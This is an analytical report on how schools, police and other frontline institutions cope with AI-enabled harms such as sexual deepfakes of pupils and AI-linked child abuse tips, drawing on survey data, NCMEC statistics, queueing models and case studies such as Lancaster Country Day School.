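# Can schools, police, courts and platforms keep up with AI-enabled harms?

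## What does it mean for an institution to absorb a new harm?

AI-enabled harm is harm that people cause with artificial intelligence tools, or that these tools make much easier to cause or more common. Examples are sexual deepfakes (fabricated or altered sexual images of real people, made without their consent), computer-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and court papers that cite cases no court ever decided. Most of the people who deal with these harms work in frontline institutions, which encounter a harm directly in their ordinary duties but don't specialise in the technology behind it. These institutions are schools, local police forces, courts, and the moderation teams of online platforms.

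AI-enabled harms reach schools, police, courts and platforms first because victims see the result and rarely the tool. These institutions were already responsible for handling such cases years before the tools appeared. A pupil who finds a fake nude of herself in a group chat tells a teacher. A detective opens a tip about abuse images on someone's account and may have to work out whether the child in them is real. A court clerk must process a long complaint from someone without a lawyer, whether or not a chatbot drafted it. A platform moderator gets a request to take down a video that the person shown in it says is fake.

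*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a technology to its damage into five stages: a capability is developed, it spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully, the initial harm occurs, and wider impacts follow. Developers and regulators can act on the first two stages. Adaptation means acting on the later stages to reduce the damage, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. A society can make misuse harder or costlier (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage once it has succeeded (remedy). A school counsellor or a detective mostly provides remedy and has no control over how many cases arrive.

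### A definition that can fail

An institution absorbs a new harm when it can handle it at an acceptable standard without lasting backlog or neglect of other duties. Four measurements show whether it manages this. The backlog is the number of open cases, and it signals trouble if it keeps rising after the first shock has passed. The time to respond runs from the report to the first useful action. The error rate covers both real cases that staff dismissed and false ones that they acted on. Neglect of other duties is the hardest to see because it shows up in the figures for other work, such as burglaries that went uninvestigated while detectives examined seized phones.

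An institution has to meet all four criteria, because it can improve on one by doing worse on another. For example, a police unit could clear its backlog and shorten its response time by closing every tip unread.

Adaptation lag is the time from the first known cases of a harm to a routine, adequate response. A Pennsylvania case shows how long this can take. In November 2023, Lancaster Country Day School received an anonymous tip through the state's school-safety line, naming a pupil who was rumoured to have AI-altered nudes of other pupils. According to the Lancaster County District Attorney's Office, the school told neither the police nor ChildLine, the state's child-abuse hotline, at that time. Fortune (2024) reported that the school's then head told police the pupil had denied it. The school filed a ChildLine report in June 2024, after it had received more information, and the criminal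 investigation began when parents went to the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported in early December 2024 that police had found 347 images and videos. Pennsylvania's governor signed a new reporting law in late October 2026, which takes effect 90 days later, according to WHP 580's *New Law Tightens Reporting Rules After AI Child Porn Cases* (2026). That is more than three years after the first tip, and it will take longer still for every school to follow the law routinely.

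### Harm, reports and work

The amount of harm, the number of reports and the work each report takes are separate quantities, but public debate often treats a figure for one as a figure for another. The November tip at Lancaster was a single report, but investigators eventually identified 60 victims, 59 of them minors. Their work included a search warrant, a forensic examination of a phone and a search of records from Discord, the chat service the boys had used.

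National figures can mislead in the other direction. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for reports of online child exploitation. By NCMEC's count, reports with a link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 22-fold rise in the last year is a poor measure of harm, because NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports to Amazon's AI services, which had detected suspected abuse material in data for training models. Those reports held no usable details of an offender or victim. Of the remaining 400,000 or so, about 182,000 concerned people who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, nearly 80% of the "generative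 AI" reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse material. The real increase may still be steep, but the total number of reports cannot show its size.

A new law can change the number of reports just as abruptly. A 2024 federal act required companies to report online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, as they already did for CSAM. In 2025, reports of enticement rose 158% and reports of trafficking rose 323%. NCMEC links both increases to the act and considers the new trafficking figures a more realistic picture of a long-standing crime.

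The amount of work each report requires varies most of all. Of the 21.3 million reports the CyberTipline received in 2025, NCMEC escalated about 53,000, roughly one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Slightly more than half of the images companies sent were duplicates, and software can use a file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to recognise one that analysts have already labelled. A newly generated image matches no stored hash, so this method fails on the material that AI makes easy to produce. NCMEC told a US senator that police could act on none of Amazon's million reports, according to The Washington Times (2026). Investigators had to do little with those reports except set them aside.

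An institution's workload is the number of reports it receives multiplied by the average hours each one takes. This doesn't measure the amount of harm, so a light workload is poor evidence that little is going wrong.

### Four kinds of shortfall

When an institution fails to absorb a harm, the remedy depends on what it lacks. An institution has a capacity gap when it has too few staff hours, tools or funds for the cases arriving. The sign of this gap is that staff handle cases correctly but late, and adding hours shortens the delay. If a unit hires two more people and keeps making mistakes at the same rate, capacity was not the main problem.

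An institution has a knowledge gap when staff do not recognise the harm or do not know how to respond to it. They make mistakes even when they are not busy, and training or a one-page protocol reduces those mistakes without adding staff. According to KYW Newsradio's *Pa. lawmakers want to expand mandatory reporting requirements to cover AI deepfakes*, several school districts delayed reporting because they did not know how to handle the images.

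That could be ignorance, but it could equally be a legal gap, in which the law or an institution's own rules leave it unclear who must or may act. One way to tell is to ask a competent lawyer. If the lawyer can identify a duty the teacher didn't know about, the problem is ignorance, but if the lawyer can't find one either, the gap is in the law. The prosecutor in Lancaster found a gap in Pennsylvania's statute, which requires school staff to report child abuse but exempted harm by one child to another except for a list of named offences that did not include AI-generated pornography. The prosecutor therefore brought no charges against the administration and urged legislators to amend the law. WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the school has since asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the affair on the ground that it met its legal duties. The Pennsylvania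 House Democrats, promoting the bill that became the new law, cited this case and one other in which nobody told the police, and argued that the silence had led to more victims.

An incentive gap, where the institution could act but loses little by not acting, is the hardest to demonstrate. The best evidence would be a response that improves soon after inaction becomes expensive or embarrassing, while staff, training and legal powers stay the same. Amazon's reports may be an example. NCMEC named Amazon's AI unit among twelve companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked the information needed to tell where an offence had happened. It then noted significant improvement from three of the twelve, including Amazon's unit, in the first months of 2026. Amazon says that it has cut false positives and will include actionable details where it has them. Such a quick change suggests that fuller reports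 had been possible earlier, but it could also mean that engineers had needed a year to build the means to produce them.

### What happens to a queue near its limit

As new cases approach the number an institution can handle, delays grow faster than intuition suggests. In the simplest queue model, cases arrive at random and independently of one another, the time each takes also varies at random, and a single team works through them. If an average of λ cases arrive each month and the team can clear an average of μ (say, 100), the average time from arrival to closure is 1/(μ − λ) months, as long as λ is smaller than μ. Multiplying that time by λ gives the average number of open cases.

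| Arrivals per month | Average time to closure | Average open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 days | 1 |
| 90 | 3 days | 9 |
| 98 | 15 days | 49 |
| 99 | 30 days | 99 |
| 110 | no stable average | grows by 10 a month |

When arrivals rise from 90 to 98, an increase of about 9%, the delay becomes five times as long. This happens because cases arrive at random. A team cannot save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one, and the less slack it has, the longer each burst of cases takes to clear. An institution can therefore seem to cope for years and then deteriorate within months, after an increase that seemed too small to justify a budget request.

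Harder cases can lengthen delays just as more cases can. If arrivals stay at 90 a month but each case takes 10% longer because someone must establish whether an image is real, the team can clear about 91 a month. The average time to closure then rises from 3 days to 33.

When arrivals exceed 100 a month, the model's backlog grows without limit. At 110, it grows by 10 cases a month and reaches about 120 after a year. If arrivals then fell to 98, the team would reduce the backlog by only two cases a month and would need about five years to clear it.

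Managers usually respond by sorting cases by urgency. Suppose 20 of each month's cases are urgent and staff drop everything else when one comes in. With 98 arrivals in total, urgent cases now take about nine hours on average and the others nearly 19 days, while the average over all cases stays at 15 days. With 110 arrivals, urgent cases still take nine hours, but staff can handle only 80 of the other 90. The backlog still grows by 10 a month, now entirely among cases marked as able to wait. Sorting is still worth doing when a child may be in danger, but it depends on staff being able to tell which cases are urgent, and with an unfamiliar harm they often can't.

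Unlike the model, real offices have several workers and cases of very uneven length. More importantly, real backlogs rarely grow forever, because people give up or staff find ways to close files.

### How overloaded staff ration attention

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of how institutions do this. It covers public agencies whose workers deal with citizens face to face and have wide discretion, including schools, police and lower courts. These workers have more cases than they can handle properly, unclear goals, and few reliable measures of how well they are doing. They cope by inventing routines, and Lipsky's central claim is that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out", whatever the legislature wrote.

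Lipsky described three ways workers respond. They develop habits that limit demand and stretch their resources, they lower their goals for the job, and they change how they see clients, so that the people who get less seem to need or deserve less. Workers can do all of this in good faith. Lipsky assumed that most staff try to do a good job, and Chang and Brewer (2022), who reviewed later research, note that studies often depict them as well-meaning people coping with dilemmas.

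Lipsky's chapter *Rationing Services* shows how an agency can shed work without refusing anyone. It can make people wait, demand a written complaint where a telephone call would do, keep quiet about what it offers, or treat applicants coldly enough that some do not return. To protect tenants, Boston required housing inspectors to try more than once to reach a complainant. Some inspectors learned to call when nobody was likely to be home, and after three failed attempts they could drop the case. In one legal-aid programme, about 40% of eligible clients who got an appointment for the following week did not keep it. Some of their problems may have gone away, but other clients presumably went without a lawyer, and they no longer counted as a backlog.

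Lipsky also doubted that extra staff would cure the overload, because demand for a free service tends to rise to meet the supply. He compared this to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane drew enough new drivers to bring back the traffic jam. For AI-enabled harm, the argument needs a distinction between demand for help and the amount of harm, which Lipsky had less reason to draw. Hiring a counsellor may well lead more victims of deepfakes to come forward, but it does not cause more pupils to make deepfakes. Reports would then rise while harm stayed level or fell, and the school's record would look worse even though the school had improved.

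The account makes testable predictions about how an institution will respond to a sudden new harm. Staff will first classify the harm as something familiar, such as bullying or a rumour, and handle it as they usually handle such cases. As cases increase, the unofficial threshold for taking one seriously will rise, and managers will put the number of cases handled ahead of the care each one receives. Victims who can wait, make their case in writing and persist will get better results than those who can't. Recorded backlogs will understate how far the institution has fallen behind.

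The theory has limits here. Lipsky drew it from American public services of the 1970s and warned that it would not fit every case evenly. Platforms, by contrast, are private firms that can lose customers and automate much of the work. Overload also does not explain Lancaster, where a single tip went unreported under a law that did not clearly require a report.

Lipsky's last prediction is that when somebody closes one of the gaps, the added demand will lead an agency to ration elsewhere unless it gets more resources. Pennsylvania's new law is a fair test of this. According to Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026), it requires teachers and other mandated reporters to tell ChildLine about all child sexual abuse material they become aware of, including material that a minor produced, and the state's Department of Human Services must forward the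 reports to law enforcement. From early 2027, cases that used to go no further than the head teacher will add to the police's workload.

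## How have schools handled sexual deepfakes of pupils?

Police workload under Pennsylvania's new law will depend on how often pupils make sexual deepfakes of each other, and nobody has a reliable count. The first widely reported US cases date from mid-2023, when boys at several middle and high schools reportedly made fake nudes of female classmates. Since then, the best evidence on prevalence has come from surveys that asked people what they had heard. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit that advocates for civil liberties online, has published two that can be compared. *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) covered the 2023–24 school year, and *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) covered the next one.

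| Had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with the school | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Students in grades 9–12 (roughly ages 14 to 18) | 15% | 12% |
| Teachers of grades 6–12 | 11% | 8% |
| Parents of children in grades 6–12 | 7% | 10% |

The falls among students and teachers are too small to be strong evidence of a real decline. Each survey reached about 800 to 1,300 people per group. If these were simple random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the fall among students would run from almost zero to nearly six percentage points, and CDT's weighting probably widens it. The figures are still evidence against a surge in known incidents between the two years. The rise among parents more likely reflects parents hearing about incidents late than a separate trend in what pupils were doing.

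### Hearing about a case and having one

Asking people whether they have heard of a deepfake measures incidents only loosely. One case in a school of 2,000 can produce hundreds of "yes" answers. False rumours are counted too, while an image that stays on one boy's phone is missed. Among students who had heard of a sexual deepfake in 2023–24, 79% said that it showed a student, which means about 12% of all students had heard of one showing a student. Of the teachers who had heard of one, 43% said that it showed a member of staff.

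Awareness of deepfakes also depends on who is asked. In the 2025 survey, 14% of teachers who used AI for many school tasks had heard of a sexual deepfake, against 4% of those who used it for few or none. Laird and colleagues treat this as a sign that the risk grows as a school uses more AI. But a teacher's use of AI to plan lessons seems unlikely to lead a pupil to make a fake nude, and teachers who know the technology may be more likely to notice deepfakes. Students hear about deepfakes more than teachers do, and the 2024 report suggests this is partly because adults never learn of some incidents. Only 34% of students thought their school did a good job of catching those responsible.

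News coverage could easily give head teachers a more alarming picture. EdCal's *Survey* (2025), an item in a newsletter for California school administrators, defines sexually explicit fakes and then gives CDT's finding that 40% of students knew of a deepfake at their school, but that figure covers every kind of deepfake, including harmless jokes. *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools*, an Associated Press story published by PBS, illustrates the scale of the problem with the steep rise in AI-related reports to the CyberTipline. Those reports are a poor measure of harm and are not counts of school cases.

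Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual exploitation, has asked young people more directly. 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* cites an earlier Thorn survey in which one in 10 minors said peers had made such images, close to CDT's figure. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 2% of young people said they had themselves made a deepfake image of someone, and 74% of those had targeted women, according to Education Week (2025). If the 2% held in a high school of 1,000 pupils, about 20 would have made one at some point, far more than known incidents suggest. But most of those images may never have circulated, or may have shown people outside the school. Joke answers and misread questions could also distort such a small percentage.

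A Stanford University team interviewed 52 people but could not establish how common sexual deepfakes are in schools. *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that some respondents had never heard of the problem in schools while others thought it common, with no pattern to who believed which. Pfefferkorn concludes that prevalence is unclear but "not overwhelmingly high", and that relatively few schools have handled a known case. She adds that schools may be dealing with incidents internally, which would hide them from outsiders.

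The CDT figures allow a rough estimate of how often a school learns of a case. If every teacher at an affected school hears about it, then 8% of teachers corresponds to about 8% of schools in a year, or one known incident per school every 12 years. If only half of the teachers hear, it is one every six years. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024) suggests that larger schools see more cases, since 17% of their teachers had heard of a sexual deepfake, against 4% at smaller schools. Even so, the typical school gets about one difficult and unfamiliar case in a decade, with perhaps dozens of victims, rather than the overloaded queue described in the previous section.

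### What teachers know before a case arrives

Staff encounter this problem too rarely to learn from practice, so schools have to prepare them. CDT surveyed teachers about whether their schools had done so.

| Share of teachers who said | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| the school or district had shared its policy on sexual deepfakes with them | 28% | 21% |
| training had covered whom to tell within the school or district | 13% | 10% |
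| training had covered how discipline rules apply | 16% | 10% |
| training had covered how to protect the privacy of the student in the image | 16% | 9% |
| training had covered how to communicate with the families | 9% | 9% |
| the school had provided some resource for victims | about 17% | 27% |

Preparation mostly got worse over the year, when it should have improved. The share of teachers who had received a policy fell from 28% to 21%. That drop is too large to be sampling error, and a decline in incidents explains little of it. In 2023–24, 54% of teachers who knew of an incident at their school had received a policy, compared with 25% of those who did not. If those two rates had stayed the same while the share who knew of an incident fell from 11% to 8%, the overall figure would have fallen only to about 27%. One guess is that districts sent out a notice when the first cases made headlines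 and never repeated it for new staff.

Help for victims did improve. CDT asked about resources for reporting an incident to the school, reporting it to the police, and getting the image taken down. The shares were 12%, 8% and 5% respectively in 2023–24, and all three were between 15% and 17% a year later, so the share for getting images removed at least tripled. The Take It Down Act, a federal law that requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a verified request, may have drawn attention to removal, although the president signed it only in May 2025, near the end of that school year.

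Laird and colleagues infer from the 54% and 25% figures that schools write policy after an incident rather than before one. This is plausible, and other answers fit the same pattern. Of teachers who knew of an incident, 80% said their school had addressed the problem in some way, compared with 38% of other teachers. But a one-time survey can't show which came first. Briefing staff on deepfakes would also make them more likely to recognise an incident and remember it when surveyed.

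In the same survey, only 34% of teachers had received a policy on *authentic* intimate images shared without consent. Pupils were sharing these long before they had image generators, and in 2023–24 it was more common than sharing fakes, with 31% of students having heard of a case. A school with a working procedure for real images would have needed to change little to cover fake ones, since the advice to staff is much the same: tell a named person, don't save or forward the picture, and protect the pupil's privacy. Most of the shortfall in 2024 therefore came from a lack of preparation for a familiar harm, and the novelty of deepfakes explains only the difference between the 34% and the 28% for deepfake policies.

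In September 2024 the EdWeek Research Center, part of the trade newspaper Education Week, surveyed a broader group of more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders. Over half had received no training on deepfakes or rated it poor, according to Education Week (2024), and 67% believed that a deepfake had misled their students. The centre surveyed educators again two years later, more than three years after the first cases. Banerji (2026) reported in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* that many of them were still not well versed in the risk.

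Surveys suggest that most pupils understand the harm sexual deepfakes do. In the 2024 CDT survey, 83% agreed that sharing one does as much damage as sharing a real image. In Thorn's survey, only 9% of young people thought deepfakes harmless, mainly on the grounds that the images aren't real, and a large majority of those under 18 knew that making them of other children is illegal. But pupils lack practical information. Just 11% told CDT in 2025 that their school had explained whom to tell if they saw a sexual deepfake.

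That matters because most of these images circulate where staff can't see them. Social media was the most common channel in the 2024 survey, named by 61% of the students and 68% of the teachers who knew of a case. Schools usually find out only when a pupil speaks up. Sameer Hinduja of the Cyberbullying Research Center told the AP that schools should update their policies and explain them better, so that students don't assume the staff are "completely oblivious".

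A lesson about nudify apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, could prompt some pupils to look for one. That is a good reason for schools to say little to pupils, though it does not apply to training teachers. Pfefferkorn found that most schools were not raising the subject with pupils and calls it debatable whether they should.

### Why schools report late

The Stanford study is the closest look at how schools respond to cases. Between June 2024 and February 2025, the team interviewed people who deal with the problem in different roles. It also obtained documents through public-records requests from four school districts, in California, New Jersey, Texas and Washington, about incidents at five schools. Pfefferkorn concludes that schools often struggle to respond correctly. Teachers generally had no training for such incidents, and schools tended to have no crisis plan for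 them. Some schools were slow to act on tips, and some told the authorities late or not at all.

The 52 respondents included only one teacher and no school leaders, whom the team was unable to recruit. Among the others were nine staff of non-governmental organisations, eight from online platforms, eight groups that train schools in online safety, and six current or former police officers. The team also chose the four districts from news reports, which seldom cover schools that handle an incident well. The findings are therefore good evidence of how a school's response can fail, but poor evidence of how often this happens. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the team's own summary, is more careful on this point and states only that "some schools" with an incident made missteps.

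Pfefferkorn offers three possible reasons for late reporting: unclear law, staff who don't know the law well enough and, as some respondents suggested, a wish to cover up the matter.

The legal uncertainty comes from how states define abuse. In most states, school staff must report suspected child sexual abuse to the police or child welfare services. Sexual abuse includes using a child to produce sexual images. A boy who turns a clothed photograph of a classmate into a sexual image has not involved her in producing it, so a teacher may not be able to tell from the statute whether the duty to report applies. The image may still be illegal, because federal law has long banned sexual images made by altering a photograph of a real child, and the maker's age is no defence.

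Dozens of states have passed laws on AI-generated abuse material, many within two or three years, but these have not fixed the problem. Most of the laws deal with whom prosecutors can charge. Pfefferkorn found that they leave open what schools must do about an incident and what should happen to the children responsible. Some of the legislators and aides the team interviewed conceded that they had not really been thinking of child offenders when they drafted their bills.

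The Lancaster case shows how hard it is to separate the three reasons even when the dates are known. Seven months passed between the tip in November 2023 and the school's report to the child-abuse hotline. The gap in Pennsylvania's statute can't be the whole explanation, because the same statute was in force when the school did report. The difference was that the school knew more by then, whereas in November it had only a rumour and the pupil's reported denial. A duty to report *suspected* abuse exists so that teachers don't have to decide whether such a denial is true, and a head who waits for firmer evidence is doing the investigator's job. The delay therefore looks like a knowledge gap, though the prosecutor's reading of the law suggests that even a well-trained head might have found no duty to act.

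Even without a duty to do so, the school could have called the police or told parents in November, and a written plan for such tips might have prompted it to act. The dates alone can't show whether it delayed to avoid a scandal. The lawsuit blames the school, which says it met its legal duties. Even if a court agrees, it will have decided only that the school complied with the law, and the school could still have handled the tip badly.

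The law is clearer about a school's duties to its own pupils. Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education, requires schools to address sexual harassment. Laird and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, in the US Department of Education's view, intimate images could create a hostile environment whether real or fake, and a school remained responsible for addressing the harassment after handing a case to the police. Schools with doubts about the hotline therefore still had to help the girls in the pictures.

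### Punishing the maker and helping the victim

Schools act firmly once they identify a culprit. In CDT's 2024 survey, 71% of teachers who knew of a sexual deepfake at their school said it had led to an expulsion, a long suspension or a referral to the police. CDT compares this with the one in ten students who said their school had provided resources to help victims go to the police, get images removed or receive counselling, and concludes that schools concentrate on punishment. The comparison overstates the contrast, because the one in ten is a share of all students, most of whom knew of no incident. The imbalance is still large among teachers who knew of one, 22% of whom said the school had provided resources to help victims report the incident to it.

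In the 2025 survey, 59% of the 37 teachers who answered the question reported severe punishments. With so few responses, the margin of error is about plus or minus 16 points, so the figure is not evidence that schools have become more lenient.

Police referrals seldom seem to lead to court. In the 2024 survey, 38% of teachers who knew of a case said it was referred to the police, but Pfefferkorn writes that criminal charges against minors for sexual deepfakes appear to be rare in the United States. Her respondents disagreed about whether minors should be charged. Many doubted that prosecution suits children who may not understand what they have done, and preferred counselling, education or a change of school. Others rejected the idea that these were merely children making bad decisions. Pfefferkorn is deeply sceptical of criminal penalties for minors, and notes that a few states now require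 counselling or an educational programme for young or first-time offenders.

Students are less forgiving than their parents. In 2024, 42% of students did not think jail was too harsh for a student who shares a sexual deepfake, while only 17% of parents approved of calling the police over a first offence. Schools therefore have no agreed standard for punishment, and some families will think a school has failed whether it is strict or lenient.

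Support for victims is scarce, which is harder to excuse because it raises no such dispute. Only 36% of teachers and 37% of students thought their school had a fair or effective way of helping the person in the image. Girls appear in these images more often than boys, but were less likely to say their school had made its procedures clear (43% against 50%). According to Pfefferkorn, an inadequate response from staff worsens a victim's trauma and destroys the family's trust in the school.

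### Which shortfall matters most

The largest gap seems to be in knowledge. The clearest sign is that nine in ten teachers had no training on whom to tell inside the school. No statute prevents schools from giving teachers this information, and a sentence in the handbook would be enough, with no extra staff needed. CDT has written a model policy that districts can adopt, as EdCal reported in September 2025.

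The legal gap is real but narrower, and it varies by state. It affects reports to outside authorities and, to some extent, discipline. In Lancaster it may have been decisive for the prosecutor, who had to decide whether anyone had broken the law. It matters less to a pupil who wants to know whether the school will believe her and help her get the picture taken down.

A shortage of staff is the hardest obstacle to assess. Known incidents are far too few to create a standing backlog, but a single one can overwhelm a school for weeks. Lancaster had 60 victims, and few schools have enough counsellors to see that many distressed people at once. Nobody in the Stanford study seems to have named staffing as the main obstacle, but the team interviewed no school leaders, who are the people most likely to complain about it.

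Schools have probably been slow to adopt a cheap remedy because they have little incentive to do so. A head teacher who can expect one known case in a decade has many more pressing things to prepare for, and the victim suffers most of the harm if the school is unprepared. Schools adopt policies after an incident, when the harm becomes visible. If this explanation is right, requiring schools to use better information will help more than just giving it to them.

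### The Illinois approach

In 2025 Illinois passed a law directing all schools to update their cyberbullying policies to cover deepfakes (Banerji, 2026, *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?*). Almost every state already requires schools to have a bullying policy, so a state can reach every school by widening the definition in a document that schools already have to maintain. Pfefferkorn describes a Texas bill that would have done much the same and also covered real nude images, which the evidence on older policies suggests are worth including.

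Two Illinois principals described what they had changed. At Willowbrook High School in Villa Park, Daniel Krause said that the district had added a definition of deepfakes and the legal consequences of making and sharing them to its policy, so that nobody could argue that the cyberbullying rules did not apply. Krause has also raised the misuse of AI in back-to-school messages to students and parents. At Buffalo Grove High School, an associate principal is Jeff Wardle's point person for reports, whereas most teachers elsewhere do not know whom to report to. Wardle has been preparing a presentation for parents and plans to bring in the school's police officer when a case seems to need investigation. He also holds "reentry meetings", in which a suspended pupil and those affected talk before they share a classroom again.

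None of this is expensive, and schools could have done most of it in 2023. Both principals spoke in August 2026, before the school year had started, so they were describing preparations, which are little evidence of how either school would cope with a real case. Both schools were also willing to talk to a reporter, so they may not be typical. A better test would be to ask teachers across Illinois whether they can name the person to tell, and to compare the results with CDT's national figure of 10%.

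Under the Illinois method, a cyberbullying policy sets out how a school defines and punishes what a pupil did, but it does not settle whether a teacher who sees the image must call a child-abuse hotline. A state with an ambiguous reporting law would still have to amend it, as Pennsylvania has done, even if it copied Illinois.

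## Can local police keep up with AI-generated abuse material and fraud?

Tips about online child abuse usually come from companies, an official of Oregon's justice department said on OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2024). A US company that finds suspected abuse material on its service must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC then passes the tip to one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task forces, which investigates it or refers it to a local police department or sheriff.

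### Where a tip waits

In November 2024, Microsoft flagged an image that someone had uploaded in a visual search on Bing. The image appeared to show the abuse of a girl, and the upload led to a home in Everett, near Boston. According to The Advocate, a local newspaper, state police investigators received the tip in early February and searched the home that month. Most of the delay, two to three months, therefore occurred before the tip reached the police, either at Microsoft, at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), or somewhere in between.

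A different organisation controls each step. The company decides how much to put in its report. Stanford researchers who studied the CyberTipline in 2024 found that its form had no dedicated field for chats, which can be the main evidence when someone blackmails a child (Associated Press, via KTVZ). NCMEC marks some reports as urgent. Task force analysts check whether the content is criminal, try to locate the suspect, and keep the case or refer it. Local commanders decide how much detective time the case gets. After a search, a forensic laboratory decides which phones and computers to examine first, and a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges.

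Marking a tip as urgent can shorten this process to hours. On 5 August 2026, the Massachusetts State Police (2026) received an escalated tip about material that looked newly made, which meant a child might still be in danger. They arrested a man within hours.

Police in England and Wales rank suspects more formally. *The policing response to the investigation of online child sexual abuse*, published in April 2026 by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, describes the scoring tool they use, which considers a suspect's past offences, access to children and other behaviour. It covers only adult men, and in November 2023 police leaders introduced a second tool that also covers women and under-18s. Forces have to rank suspects before searching their homes and devices, and HMICFRS warns that nobody knows the full risk until those searches are done.

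Referrals ranked low can wait a long time. One force had 81 referrals awaiting action, some more than a year old, and did not know the age of others. It had not checked whether any of those suspects had since become more dangerous.

The longest waits HMICFRS describes are for device examinations, which take up to two years in some forces. One force let investigators submit only one phone at a time, and the next could wait up to 12 months. Until someone examines the device, a child in an unknown image may go unidentified. Hoodline's *Boston Officials Warn Of Tidal Wave Of Online Child Abuse* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Boston Globe report, describes a similar problem in Massachusetts, where bags of seized phones and hard drives are piling up at a state police building in Milford.

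Police also have to divide detectives' time between child abuse cases and other crime. Some detectives told the Stanford researchers that they struggled to get superiors to prioritise these cases, even with detailed written descriptions of the images. A single detective could be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, which leaves less than an hour for each.

### Most of the growth came before AI

Georgia's task force was receiving about 180 tips a month in October 2013, which the unit already found taxing, according to its former leader, Debbie Garner, in Police Chief Magazine's *Protecting Children in the Digital Age*. Kansas and Louisiana started from similarly low numbers, according to HPPR's *Officials plead with Kansas parents to educate kids about internet safety* (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *Louisiana online child abuse tips up 1,200% in 10 years* (2025). Oregon's figures come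 from the state justice department's account to legislators, in the Oregon Legislative Fiscal Office's *Internet Crimes Against Children* (2025).

| Task force | Earlier tips per year | Later tips per year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | about 2,200 (2013 rate) | over 32,000 (by 2025) | 15-fold |
| Kansas | about 650 (2014) | over 11,000 (2025) | 17-fold |
| Louisiana | 809 (2013) | over 20,000 (2025, to early December) | 25-fold |
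| Oregon | 3,783 (2020) | 10,372 (2024) | nearly 3-fold |

Georgia was receiving 21,000 reports a year by October 2021, before image generators were widely available. That was almost ten times the 2013 rate, and the rate has risen by about 50% since 2021. Annual growth slowed from roughly 33% to 11% as AI image tools spread. Part of the slowdown occurred because in 2024 NCMEC began bundling reports about the same widespread incident. But even with a generous allowance for bundling, most of the growth came before these tools spread.

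Task forces were also falling behind before AI. In 2019, the Gainesville Times' *GBI* reported that the workload of Garner's task force had nearly tripled in five and a half years while staffing had stayed the same. Garner now writes that investigators often cannot pursue cases they once took on routinely. Louisiana's task force said in an October 2025 memo that its work had gone from mainly proactive to "almost entirely reactive", and the offenders it no longer looks for are not counted in any backlog.

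British figures show the same early growth. Referrals to the National Crime Agency (NCA), which receives most of the industry's reports and sorts them for local forces, rose from 25,645 in 2019 to 72,161 in 2023. The number it sent on to forces then rose 66%, from 12,469 in 2023 to 20,704 in 2024. HMICFRS attributes this to the growing number of referrals to the NCA and discusses AI in only a few paragraphs. But its inspections ran from 2021 to 2025, so they would have missed most of any later surge.

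Tips to some American task forces have also risen steeply in recent years. Indiana received 29,635 tips in 2025, up 38%, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *As online child exploitation tips climb, Indiana governor calls for tougher controls* (2026). CommonWealth Beacon's opinion article *Massachusetts is failing to keep kids safe online* reports a 77% annual increase in that state, to more than 23,000. The federal act that made companies report online enticement probably explains part of these increases. In Oregon, tips about enticement rose from 409 in 2023 to 1,886 in 2024, while tips about abuse images fell 12%.

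### What the AI counts measure

Police as well as the public have misread the national total of 1.5 million AI-linked reports in 2025. In Route Fifty's *AI driving rise in child sexual abuse material cases* (2026), the commander of North Dakota's task force describes it as a 1,300% increase over the previous year, but that was the rise from 2023 to 2024. The rise to 1.5 million was over 2,000%, and most of it came from Amazon's unusable reports. North Dakota itself received about 2,700 tips of all kinds.

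Those Amazon reports came from software that matched files in Amazon's training data to a database of known images of real victims, according to Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society. They did not concern AI-made images. Amazon could tick the "Generative AI" box on the CyberTipline form because it found the files while building an AI model. Techdirt points out that a company would tick the same box to report a user who had just generated an abuse image. Many of the matches may have been wrong. For 2025, Amazon lists 26,500 reports of confirmed abuse material and 1,120,171 of suspected material.

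The 400,000 or so reports from everyone else are tips rather than victims or images, and many do not establish what part AI played, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). According to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, just over 7,000 were about users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. Far more were about users who had tried to generate it. A failed attempt can still be a useful lead, since it may point to an adult with a sexual interest in children, but it does not give police another image to examine.

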